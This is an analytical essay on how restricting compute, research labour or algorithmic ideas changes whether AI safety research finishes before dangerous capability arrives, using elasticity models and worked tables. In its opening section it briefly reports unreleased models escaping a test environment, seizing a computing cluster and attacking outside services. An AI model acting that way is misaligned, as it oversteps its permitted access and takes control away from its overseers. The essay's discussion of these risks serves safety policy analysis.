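# How Limits on Compute, Researchers and Algorithms Affect AI Safety and AI Capability Progress

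## What is being restricted, and why it matters which input

Capability research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, and safety research aims to make them less likely to do serious harm. Both need chips, people and ideas, and they largely share them, since the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") systems also do safety research on the same machines. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed limits on each of these inputs, usually to gain time. How much that time helps depends on which kind of research the limit slows more. There is no reason to expect the same result from cutting the world's chips to a tenth, halving the number of AI researchers, and banning the publication of new training methods.

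### Two kinds of progress, and why their order matters

Capability progress is growth in what AI systems can do, including dangerous things. One measure is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that a model can finish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about four minutes for one Claude model in March 2024 and 12 hours for a different one two years later. Whether a skill is dangerous often depends on who uses it. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence effort, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, which defenders can patch but attackers could exploit.

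Safety progress is growth in the knowledge and methods that make AI systems of a given capability less likely to cause catastrophe. The definition holds capability fixed because a weak system is fairly harmless even if no one has studied how to make it safe. The main part of safety research is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also counts interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and testing. The catastrophe in Gan's economic model is an irreversible loss of human control. It becomes more likely as AI models improve, because a more capable model with the wrong goals is better able to escape its developers. Something like a small version of this has already happened. In July 2026, according to IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank), unreleased OpenAI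 models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services.

Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), describes safety progress as the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), build on Carlsmith's simplified picture, in which a developer has a *safety range*, the capability level it can handle safely, and a *capability frontier*, the level it has reached. The danger begins when the capability frontier passes the safety range. A safety method that arrives a year after the model it was needed for may be useless, since a permanent loss of control leaves no second attempt. So the speed of either kind of progress matters mainly relative to the other. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how it uses AI in its own research,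 OpenAI admits that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace.

The general principle behind this is differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Existential risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, no ban on it can be fully effective, and that with some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He concluded that they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For instance, vaccines should come before biological weapons. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he added that a technology's impact depends on when it is developed, by whom and in what context, and that funding can change all of these.

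*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) develops the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. It gives climate policy, which favours low-emission technologies over the ones they replace, as an existing example. According to the paper, using the principle requires foreseeing what a technology will do and being able to shift its timing, both of which it finds are sometimes possible.

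The principle is hard to apply to AI. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth getting early, because it could help with other dangers. The remedies for dangerous AI also come largely from the same laboratories that create the danger. In one respect, though, AI is easier to restrict than Bostrom's argument might suggest. His pessimism about bans applied to technologies that do not rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants, and frontier AI does rely on such plants. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), sees significant leverage in AI's need for large amounts of computing power from one very specific supply chain. This helps explain why so many proposals target chips.

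### The three inputs

The first input is compute, meaning the chips and running time used for AI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the world had had only a tenth as many chips then, its total AI compute would have been no more than OpenAI alone was using.

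Researchers are the second input. Two researchers at Anthropic spent about a week working on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers.

The third input is algorithmic ideas. The best-known example is the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models. Here, "algorithmic progress" means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Ideas can also spread in ways that chips cannot. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists some of these routes: publications, rumours, training on the output of a rival's model, or simply learning that something is possible.

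Compute can be further divided into three kinds, and different restrictions affect different kinds. Training compute builds a model. Experiment compute tests ideas, mostly before anyone commits to a large training run. Inference compute runs a finished model for paying customers or the company's own staff.

Final training runs appear to account for a small share of AI companies' spending on research compute. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6 percent of the research and development spending. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed enough when they went public for similar estimates,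 which put final runs at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai. These estimates cover only three companies, have wide error bars, and measure spending rather than calculations performed. The OpenAI totals also rest partly on projections that the company showed to investors. Still, the estimated share is less than a quarter at all three companies, which suggests that a cap on the size of a training run would leave most research compute unrestricted.

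These divisions describe what a chip is doing at a given moment, not whose purpose it serves, which can change overnight. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. Safety researchers train models, run experiments and use inference just as capability researchers do, and any chip they are using is unavailable to capability researchers.

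### Compute now buys research labour

Until recently, chips and researchers could be treated as separate inputs, but that is no longer a good approximation. Before June 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that work through a task on their own) ran for less total time than the company's researchers worked. By mid-August, they supplied 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that such spending at OpenAI doubles roughly every month. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026.

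Anthropic warns that counting lines of code overstates the gain. People still choose the direction, and very little of what OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

Safety researchers can buy labour in the same way. Anthropic gave the weak-supervisor problem to a group of Claude agents, which closed 97 percent of the gap, compared with 23 percent for the two people. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. This was a favourable test, because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. But it was real safety work, and the agents designed every experiment.

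*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats AI research labour as a separate use of compute from training and experiments. This labour is inference, the same operation a model performs when it answers a customer. Limiting chips therefore also limits research labour, and limiting hiring has less effect if a company can rent more chips instead. How much less depends on how easily chips can replace researchers, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution.

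### The restrictions

The main proposals and policies differ in where they first take hold.

| Restriction | What it does | Input it reaches first |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Bar the sale of advanced chips, or of the machines that make them, to certain countries | All compute in those countries |
| Cap on training runs | Limits the compute that may go into any one model | Training compute |
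| Pause | Stops the improvement of frontier models for a time | Training compute, and in strict versions experiment compute |
| Limits on hiring or migration | Keep researchers out of a company, a field or a country | Researchers |
| Research bans and secrecy | Forbid work on certain methods, or keep the results from spreading | Algorithmic ideas |
| Capability compute cap | Limits the share of a developer's compute that may go to capability research | Compute and AI labour for capability work |
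| Waiting period | Delays the date at which a new model may do AI research | AI research labour |

Several of these are forms of *pacing*, which means deliberately delaying the development of AI of a given capability. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing. The options in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published that August, included a pause, compute shares and a nine-month waiting period.

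The restrictions in the table also differ in whether they apply to everyone who uses the input or exempt safety work. Chip export controls restrict safety and capability experiments alike in the country they target, while a capability compute cap is designed to restrict only capability work. A pause can do either, and its effect on safety research depends almost entirely on its terms. Gan's scenario starts with a laboratory that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. If a pause sends all compute to customers, the safety share falls to zero. If it moves the capability research compute to safety work, the safety share rises to 55 percent. Dedicated capability research stops in both cases.

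Exempting safety work from restrictions is hard. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to distinguish safety research from capability research, partly because companies know more than their regulators and most projects involve both. Safety research can also advance capabilities as a by-product, known as a capability spillover, so an exemption would allow some capability progress even if everyone were honest. Companies' promises about safety work also have a poor record. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then for aligning superintelligence, over four years. It disbanded the team responsible in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reports that it broke the commitment.

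When a rule closes off one use of compute, the compute goes to other uses. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 percent the following week, and increased use by other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. A restriction that does not specify where the freed compute should go will often just shift capability research to other models.

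### Why the two arrival dates move together

The same inputs affect both when dangerous AI arrives and when adequate safety methods arrive, so it is a mistake to forecast the two dates separately and then ask how much delay would close the gap. Cheap chips bring forward both dangerous models and the safety experiments that need those chips. A shortage of skilled researchers slows both kinds of work. An idea that makes training cheaper helps everyone who trains models, including safety teams.

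Safety research also gets some of its inputs from capability research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, present the other side's argument that alignment researchers need capable models to study, because results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, and to use as assistants. If most safety progress comes from work with capable models, then slowing the frontier also slows safety research, and much of the hoped-for benefit disappears.

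They reply that pace still matters even then. If development runs twice as fast, each generation of models is the best available for only half as long, so researchers get half the time to learn from it before a more dangerous one replaces it. That seems right, but it assumes that the slowdown leaves safety researchers with the people and chips to use the extra time. Some things that safety requires depend on calendar time rather than chips, such as legislation and serial research, where each step needs the result of the one before. These weaken the link between the two dates but don't remove it.

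In a made-up example, dangerous capability is two years away at the present pace and adequate safety is three years away. The example simplifies by having safety arrive on a single date, whereas in Gan's model it accumulates gradually, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides. A restriction that halves the pace of both kinds of research delays the danger to four years and safety to six, which doubles the unprotected period from one year to two. If the restriction halves the pace of capability research but slows safety research by only a fifth, safety arrives after three years and nine months, three months before the danger. If it slows capability research by a quarter and halves the pace of safety research, the danger arrives after two years and eight months, and safety arrives more than three years later.

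## A simple model of when a restriction helps safety

A restriction can slow capability research more than safety research, or the reverse, depending on how heavily each field relies on the restricted input. Economists have a standard way to express that reliance, which leads to a short condition for when a restriction helps safety.

### The elasticity condition

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output when one input changes by one percent and the others stay fixed. If capability research has a compute elasticity of 0.45, one percent less compute slows the research by about 0.45 percent.

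A production function describes how inputs combine into an output. A popular choice for research is the Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results:

pace = k × L^a × C^b

L is research labour, C is compute, and k is a constant that covers everything else. The exponents a and b are the elasticities, which stay the same however scarce an input becomes. The function also lets one input make up for another, so a field that loses chips can keep its pace by adding enough researchers.

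Suppose a field has to cover a fixed distance to reach a milestone, such as dangerous capability or adequate safety. The time this takes is the distance divided by the pace. If a restriction divides compute by r, the pace falls by a factor of r^b and the time grows by the same factor. Gan uses this relation with an exponent of one half, so halving the compute for capability research slows that research to about 71 percent of its original pace.

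A general cut removes the same proportion of compute from both fields. If dangerous capability is Tc years away and adequate safety is Ts years away before the cut, they are Tc × r^bc and Ts × r^bs years away after it, where bc and bs are the compute elasticities of capability and safety research. The cut therefore multiplies the ratio of safety's time to capability's time by r^(bs − bc). This lowers the ratio only if capability research has the higher compute elasticity. For safety to arrive first when it would otherwise come second, the cut must also be large enough that r^(bc − bs) exceeds Ts/Tc.

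*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) derives a closely related condition from a different model. Competing developers buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win a race, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. Both grow as a power of the compute spent on them. Higher-performing systems are also harder to make safe, and a separate trade-off exponent sets how much harder. If the developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if the trade-off exponent is greater than safety's compute elasticity divided by performance's. When each one percent of extra performance reduces safety by one percent, the trade-off exponent is one, and this reduces to the condition above. Their model has no arrival dates, and its developers choose how to respond to the price, so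 the condition does not seem to be an artefact of either model.

### An illustration

Suppose that dangerous capability is 3 years away and adequate safety is 5 years away. Capability research has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which are near the middle of the published range, and safety research has exponents of 0.8 and 0.2. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

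The exponent for safety in particular is an assumption, because nobody has measured it. Jensen and colleagues assume that safety grows as a power of compute. They point to a few safety benchmarks where it does, but acknowledge that this has been studied far less than performance. The case for a low exponent rests mostly on impressions. One commenter in the online discussion *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* thinks that much current safety research needs little compute, and could not recall any safety experiment near the scale of training a frontier model. The commenter does give interpretability work at Anthropic as a counterexample.

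| Restriction | Years to dangerous capability | Years to adequate safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Fourfold cut in all compute | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Fourfold cut, safety research exempt | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Fourfold cut, if safety's compute exponent is 0.45 | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| Fourfold cut, if safety's compute exponent is 0.6 | 5.6 | 11.5 |
| Half of all research labour | 4.4 | 8.7 |

The fourfold cut shortens the unprotected period from two years to one, but the danger still comes first. Safety comes first only if the cut is more than about 7.7-fold. With a 7.7-fold cut, both milestones are about seven and a half years away. If safety research keeps all its compute, a cut of about 3.1-fold is enough.

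If safety's compute exponent is 0.45, the same as capability's, no general cut changes whether safety or capability comes first. At 0.6, every general cut makes safety's position worse. Capability's exponent matters just as much, and published figures for it range from 0.2 in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) to about 0.67 in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). If safety's exponent is 0.2, no general cut can put safety first when capability's exponent is also 0.2, but a roughly threefold cut can when capability's is about 0.67.

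Meeting the elasticity condition also doesn't guarantee a shorter unprotected period. If safety's exponent is 0.4, capability still has the higher elasticity, and a fourfold cut lowers the ratio of the two times from 1.67 to 1.56. But safety now arrives after 8.7 years, so the unprotected period grows from 2 years to 3.1. For safety to arrive first, the cut would have to be about 27,000-fold. In this illustration, a small cut shortens the unprotected period only if safety's exponent is below 0.27, which is considerably stricter than the elasticity condition. The stricter requirement matters if risk builds up each month a dangerous model is in use, as part of it does in Gan's model.

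Cutting labour has the opposite effect to cutting compute. If half of all researchers left both fields, dangerous capability would be 4.4 years away and safety 8.7 years away. The exponents in each field sum to one, so a field that depends less on compute must depend more on labour by the same amount. Safety's compute exponent is 0.25 lower than capability's and its labour exponent is 0.25 higher, so cutting labour by the same factor as compute reverses the compute cut's effect on the ratio of the two times. Both times are then multiplied by that factor, and their ratio is unchanged.

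The exponents sum to one only if doubling both inputs doubles the pace, which may not be true. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes a penalty for research done in parallel, because each extra researcher working at the same time adds less. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) estimated exponents for computer vision research that sum to less than 0.5 in pooled data. If the exponents don't have to sum to one, a cut in compute and a cut in labour can both favour the same field. For example, if safety's labour exponent were 0.4 instead of 0.8, halving all research labour would improve safety's relative position too.

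### Uncertain dates

Nobody knows either date, so it makes more sense to ask how a restriction changes the chance that safety comes first. Suppose each date follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that taking twice as long as the median is as likely as taking half as long. With a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale, dangerous capability has a two-thirds chance of arriving between about 1.6 and 5.5 years from now, and safety has the same chance of arriving between about 2.7 and 9.1 years from now.

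Safety comes first when the logarithm of its arrival time is smaller than capability's. The difference between the two logarithms, safety minus capability, also follows a bell curve, centred on log(5/3), or 0.51. If the arrival times are independent, the curve's standard deviation is 0.6 × √2, or 0.85. The chance that safety comes first is the area under the curve below zero, about 27 percent. A fourfold cut lowers the centre by 0.25 × log 4, or 0.35, which raises the chance to 42 percent.

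If the dates have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is 0.6 × √(2(1 − ρ)). With a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.38, less than half its value when the dates are uncorrelated.

| Restriction | Chance that safety comes first, independent dates | Same, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 9% |
| Fourfold cut in all compute | 42% | 33% |
| Fourfold cut, safety research exempt | 55% | 62% |
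| Fourfold cut, if safety's compute exponent is 0.6 | 20% | 3% |

If the dates are independent, safety can come first by luck, because capability research may hit an obstacle that safety research avoids. If they are highly correlated, most surprises affect both fields, so luck rarely puts safety first without a restriction, but it is also less likely to cancel an advantage that a restriction creates. The general cut shifts the difference between the dates by 0.35 on the log scale in safety's favor in both cases. That is 0.4 standard deviations of the difference if the dates are independent and 0.9 if their correlation is 0.8. The cut raises the chance that safety comes first by 15 percentage points in the first case and 24 in the second.

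Since the two fields share most of their inputs, the correlated column is probably closer to the truth. In that column, a mistake about the exponents also does proportionally more harm. If safety's compute exponent is really 0.6, the cut reduces a 9 percent chance to 3 percent.

### Inputs that cannot replace each other

The Cobb-Douglas function belongs to a larger family, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution functions. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one to describe how compute and labour combine in AI research. Leaving aside the other terms in their model, it is:

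pace = k × (g × C^p + (1 − g) × L^p)^(1/p), where p = (s − 1)/s

The weight g measures how much compute matters at the start, and s is the elasticity of substitution. When s is one, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. When s is above one, the inputs replace each other easily. As s falls below one, each input becomes less useful without the other, and at zero output depends only on the scarcer input. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of s for capability research fall on opposite sides of one.

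If s is 0.5 in both fields and the compute weights are 0.45 for capability and 0.2 for safety, the compute elasticities start at those weights and rise as compute gets scarcer. A fourfold cut then puts dangerous capability about 7 years away and safety about 8, both later than before. The order reverses at a 6.7-fold cut, which isn't far from 7.7.

The difference is bigger if the fields can add labour to make up for lost chips. With the Cobb-Douglas function, capability research recovers from a fourfold cut by roughly tripling its labour. When s is 0.5, capability research can't get above 56 percent of its old pace however much labour it adds, whereas safety research recovers fully with four times the labour. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates a similar ceiling on progress when compute stays fixed and labour grows without limit. If the two inputs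 start with equal weight, progress can speed up at most 2 times when s is 0.5 and 32 times when s is about 0.83, and it has no upper limit in the Cobb-Douglas case. So if labour is about to become abundant, poor substitution makes a compute limit more durable and, if safety needs less compute, more favourable to safety.

If the inputs cannot replace each other at all, the outcome depends on which field has compute to spare. If compute already limits capability progress, a fourfold cut in compute quadruples the time capability takes, to 12 years. A safety field that had twice the compute it could use would take only twice as long, or 10 years, so safety would arrive before the danger.

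Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the true shape of this function, since it depends on how human and AI researchers differ, but they think its elasticities may still be measurable. Those elasticities would be enough to judge a small restriction, but a tenfold cut would take both fields well outside the range anyone has measured.

### Labour that runs on chips

The illustration treats labour and compute as separate inputs, but AI agents running on chips now do part of the research. Suppose one percent less compute also means half a percent less research labour in both fields. Capability's total compute elasticity then rises from 0.45 to 0.725, and safety's from 0.2 to 0.6. The difference between them halves, so the compute cut needed for safety to come first rises from a factor of 7.7 to about 60. If AI did all the research in both fields, each would have a total compute elasticity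 of one, and no general compute cut would change the order.

This has an awkward consequence for timing: a general compute limit favours safety most while people still do most of the research.

### Serial time, spillovers and the need for capable models

Serial research does not speed up with more inputs, and it need not slow down when compute is cut. If two of the five years of safety research are serial, a fourfold cut lengthens only the other three, and safety research finishes after about 6 years instead of 6.6. For it to finish before capability research, compute must then be cut by a factor of about 4.9 rather than 7.7. Serial work in capability research would increase the cut needed.

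Research in each field also advances the other. Suppose safety research is exempt from the fourfold cut but accounts for a tenth of the pace of capability progress as a by-product. The danger then arrives after 5.2 years instead of 5.6. If the share is above about 14 percent, the danger still arrives before safety does, despite the exemption. Capability research also produces some safety progress, which a general cut slows too. For small cuts, each field's elasticity becomes a weighted average of its own and the other's, so spillovers bring the two elasticities closer together. This shrinks the benefit of a general cut, but the cut becomes harmful only if the two spillover shares add up to more than one.

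Spillovers may be hard to avoid even in work chosen for its value to safety. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that weaknesses in AI models, such as poor conceptual reasoning and unreliability on tasks with no clear right answer, may hold back both safety research and AI research in general. Fixing them for safety researchers would then speed up both.

Some safety work needs capable models and cannot start until they exist. Suppose the last two of safety's five years of work require a model that appears two years from now, one year before the dangerous one. Under a fourfold cut that exempts safety research, the required model appears after 3.7 years and the dangerous one after 5.6. Safety researchers finish their first three years of work, wait about nine months for the model they need, and finish the rest just after the dangerous model appears. Finishing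 in time would require a cut of about 4.7 times, compared with 3.1 if none of the work had to wait for a model. The slowdown still helps safety researchers because it lengthens the interval between the two models, but they lose part of the exemption's benefit while they wait.

### Restrictions that cover only some developers, or end

Unlike a general cut, many real restrictions affect some developers more than others. Jensen and colleagues also studied a case in which only one of two competing developers gets cheaper compute. Unless the trade-off between safety and performance is weak, a small subsidy makes a disaster more likely. A large enough subsidy makes a safe outcome almost certain, because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A restriction that hits only some developers could likewise increase or reduce safety, depending on how close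 the race is afterwards.

The dates in the illustration also assume that the cut is permanent. If the fourfold cut ends after two years, dangerous capability arrives after 3.9 years and safety after 5.5. Dangerous capability still arrives first, but the unprotected period is about five months shorter than with no restriction.

They also assume that compute would otherwise stay constant, but it is growing fast. In Gan's scenario it doubles every six months, which doubles the capacity for capability research every year. If capacity in both fields grew at that rate, a fourfold cut in compute would delay the danger only from 3 years to 3.8 and safety from 5 to 5.4. The delays are short because most of the research happens in the final years, when even a quarter of the compute is a lot. For safety to arrive first, compute would have to be cut by a factor of nearly 400. The elasticity condition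 still gives the right direction for the effect, but the effect is much smaller.

Growth matters most when a restriction ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which safety research continues while the stock of installed chips keeps growing. At Gan's growth rate, a laboratory that starts a year late could repeat its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it still used half, it would pass through each level of capability twice as fast, and safety researchers would have less time with each new model than they would have had without the pause.

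## How far capability progress depends on compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives the highest published estimate of capability research's compute exponent, about 0.67. Its model assumes, partly to simplify the mathematics, that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Because of that assumption, the model can't show how far extra researchers could make up for lost chips. Separating the ways in which chips produce capability helps answer that question.

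### Three routes from chips to capability

The simplest way to use more compute to improve capabilities is a larger training run. Researchers often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute", so doubling efficiency counts the same as doubling training compute. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 is associated with a gain of about 6.5 points. A tenfold increase therefore corresponds to about 15 points, close to the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The relationship between the score and the logarithm of compute has been close to linear over many orders of magnitude.

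Compute also improves capability through experiments that find better methods, but these gains are hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency, which range from 1.5-fold for the first stage of training at small scale to tenfold for the whole training process. Epoch AI warns that relaxing the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by a factor of nearly ten.

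*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes 46 percent (range 31 to 71 percent) of the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete to better algorithms, and the rest to more compute. The experiments used to develop better algorithms also need chips, so less than 46 percent of the growth might remain without more chips.

The newest way to use compute to speed up capability progress is to run AI models as researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. This use of compute adds labour, which increases the number of ideas and speeds up coding, but testing the ideas still takes compute for experiments.

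### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

A company that loses chips can design its experiments more carefully, drop weak ideas before testing them and run smaller tests. The elasticity of substitution measures how well that works. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from the behaviour of four laboratories: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

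They assume that a company buys the cheapest mix of researchers and chips that will produce the research it wants. In that case:

log(compute / labour) = s × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

If chips get one percent cheaper relative to researchers and companies respond by using two percent more compute per researcher, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, s, is 2. The baseline estimate of s is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, researchers can easily replace compute.

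The alternative model replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in a frontier training run. It assumes that experiments have to grow as AI models grow, because a small experiment may not show what will work in a large model. In this version, the estimate of s is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

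The same data lead to opposite conclusions because the two models use different prices for compute. Over the decade, companies' spending shifted from wages towards compute. The baseline model uses the price of a unit of computation, which fell sharply relative to wages. In that model, companies were spending a growing share on something that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when one input can replace another. The alternative model uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so fast. In that model, the growing share went to something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that companies could not do without it.

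Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had relatively better data for the baseline model, but they point out that adding training compute to the regression changed the answer, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct. The baseline estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. The lower figure is within the margin of error of one and no longer implies easy substitution. The alternative model's estimate stayed near or below zero in all their checks.

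The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu assume it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which implies that research compute was closer to nine times training compute. A constant error in this ratio would not affect the results, because the regression uses only changes, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The alternative model is especially vulnerable, because a fixed ratio keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data. Its estimate of s then depends entirely on how headcount moved with prices at a given level of training compute, which is weak evidence that labour cannot replace experiments.

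The predicted effect of a cut in compute depends heavily on the choice of model. The table below shows the effect of a fourfold cut in experiment compute, assuming that training runs stay the same size and that compute has a starting weight of 0.45.

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace of algorithmic progress after the cut | Labour needed to restore the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (baseline estimate) | 61% | 1.9 times as much |
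| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 54% | 3.1 times as much |
| 0 (near-frontier experiments) | 25% | No amount is enough |

The baseline model can't be right for very large cuts in compute. With these numbers, it implies that research would continue at 38 percent of its old pace with no chips at all, but researchers in this field need computers to test their ideas. The model may still be fairly accurate for small changes.

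The alternative model counts experiments relative to the size of a training run, so a restriction that shrinks experiment compute and training runs by the same factor leaves the number of near-frontier experiments unchanged. In the model, algorithmic progress then continues at the same pace, and the company loses only the benefit of larger training runs. A cap on training runs alone would let a company run more near-frontier experiments. These results assume that the company cares only about improving models of the size it can still train, which is doubtful if a rival is training larger ones.

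### What sped up Anthropic's research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

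METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

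METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Outsiders can't check the 80 percent estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

If AI has doubled the pace of capability progress, it must have increased research labour by much more than that. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Training compute supplies part of the growth in capability, so methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused. If labour and experiment compute matter equally,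 each has an exponent of one half, and labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra guesses that AI has currently multiplied research labour by about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

This calculation assumes that experiment compute has stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that it has. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them more compute. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments use different compute. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

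pace of software progress = k × labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also multiplies its research compute by K. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, AI contributes 55 percent of that speed-up and the extra compute 45 percent. If the two together account for METR's 80 percent, AI accounts for 44 percent and research compute for 36 percent.

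Tadepalli takes the exponents from Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research) rather than estimating them, and argues that the conclusion does not depend on this particular equation. The exponents fit an earlier guess by METR (2026) that making researchers about 3.5 times as productive would double the overall pace of research and development, since 3.5^0.55 is almost exactly 2, but both the exponents and the guess are judgements rather than measurements.

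Spending offers a rough check on the exponents, because each input's exponent equals its share of spending if a company minimises its costs and the exponents sum to one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. With a labour exponent of one third instead of 0.55, AI's share of the acceleration would fall to about 27 percent, so any error may well be in Tadepalli's favour.

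The weaker part of the argument is the assumed increase in research compute, which Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives. Chips cost money, and those a company already has may be in use for training or serving customers. If researchers became four times as productive but Anthropic raised research compute only 1.5-fold beyond its previous trend, AI would account for about 80 percent of the combined effect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute and includes a first snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. A few years of such data would do much to settle the question.

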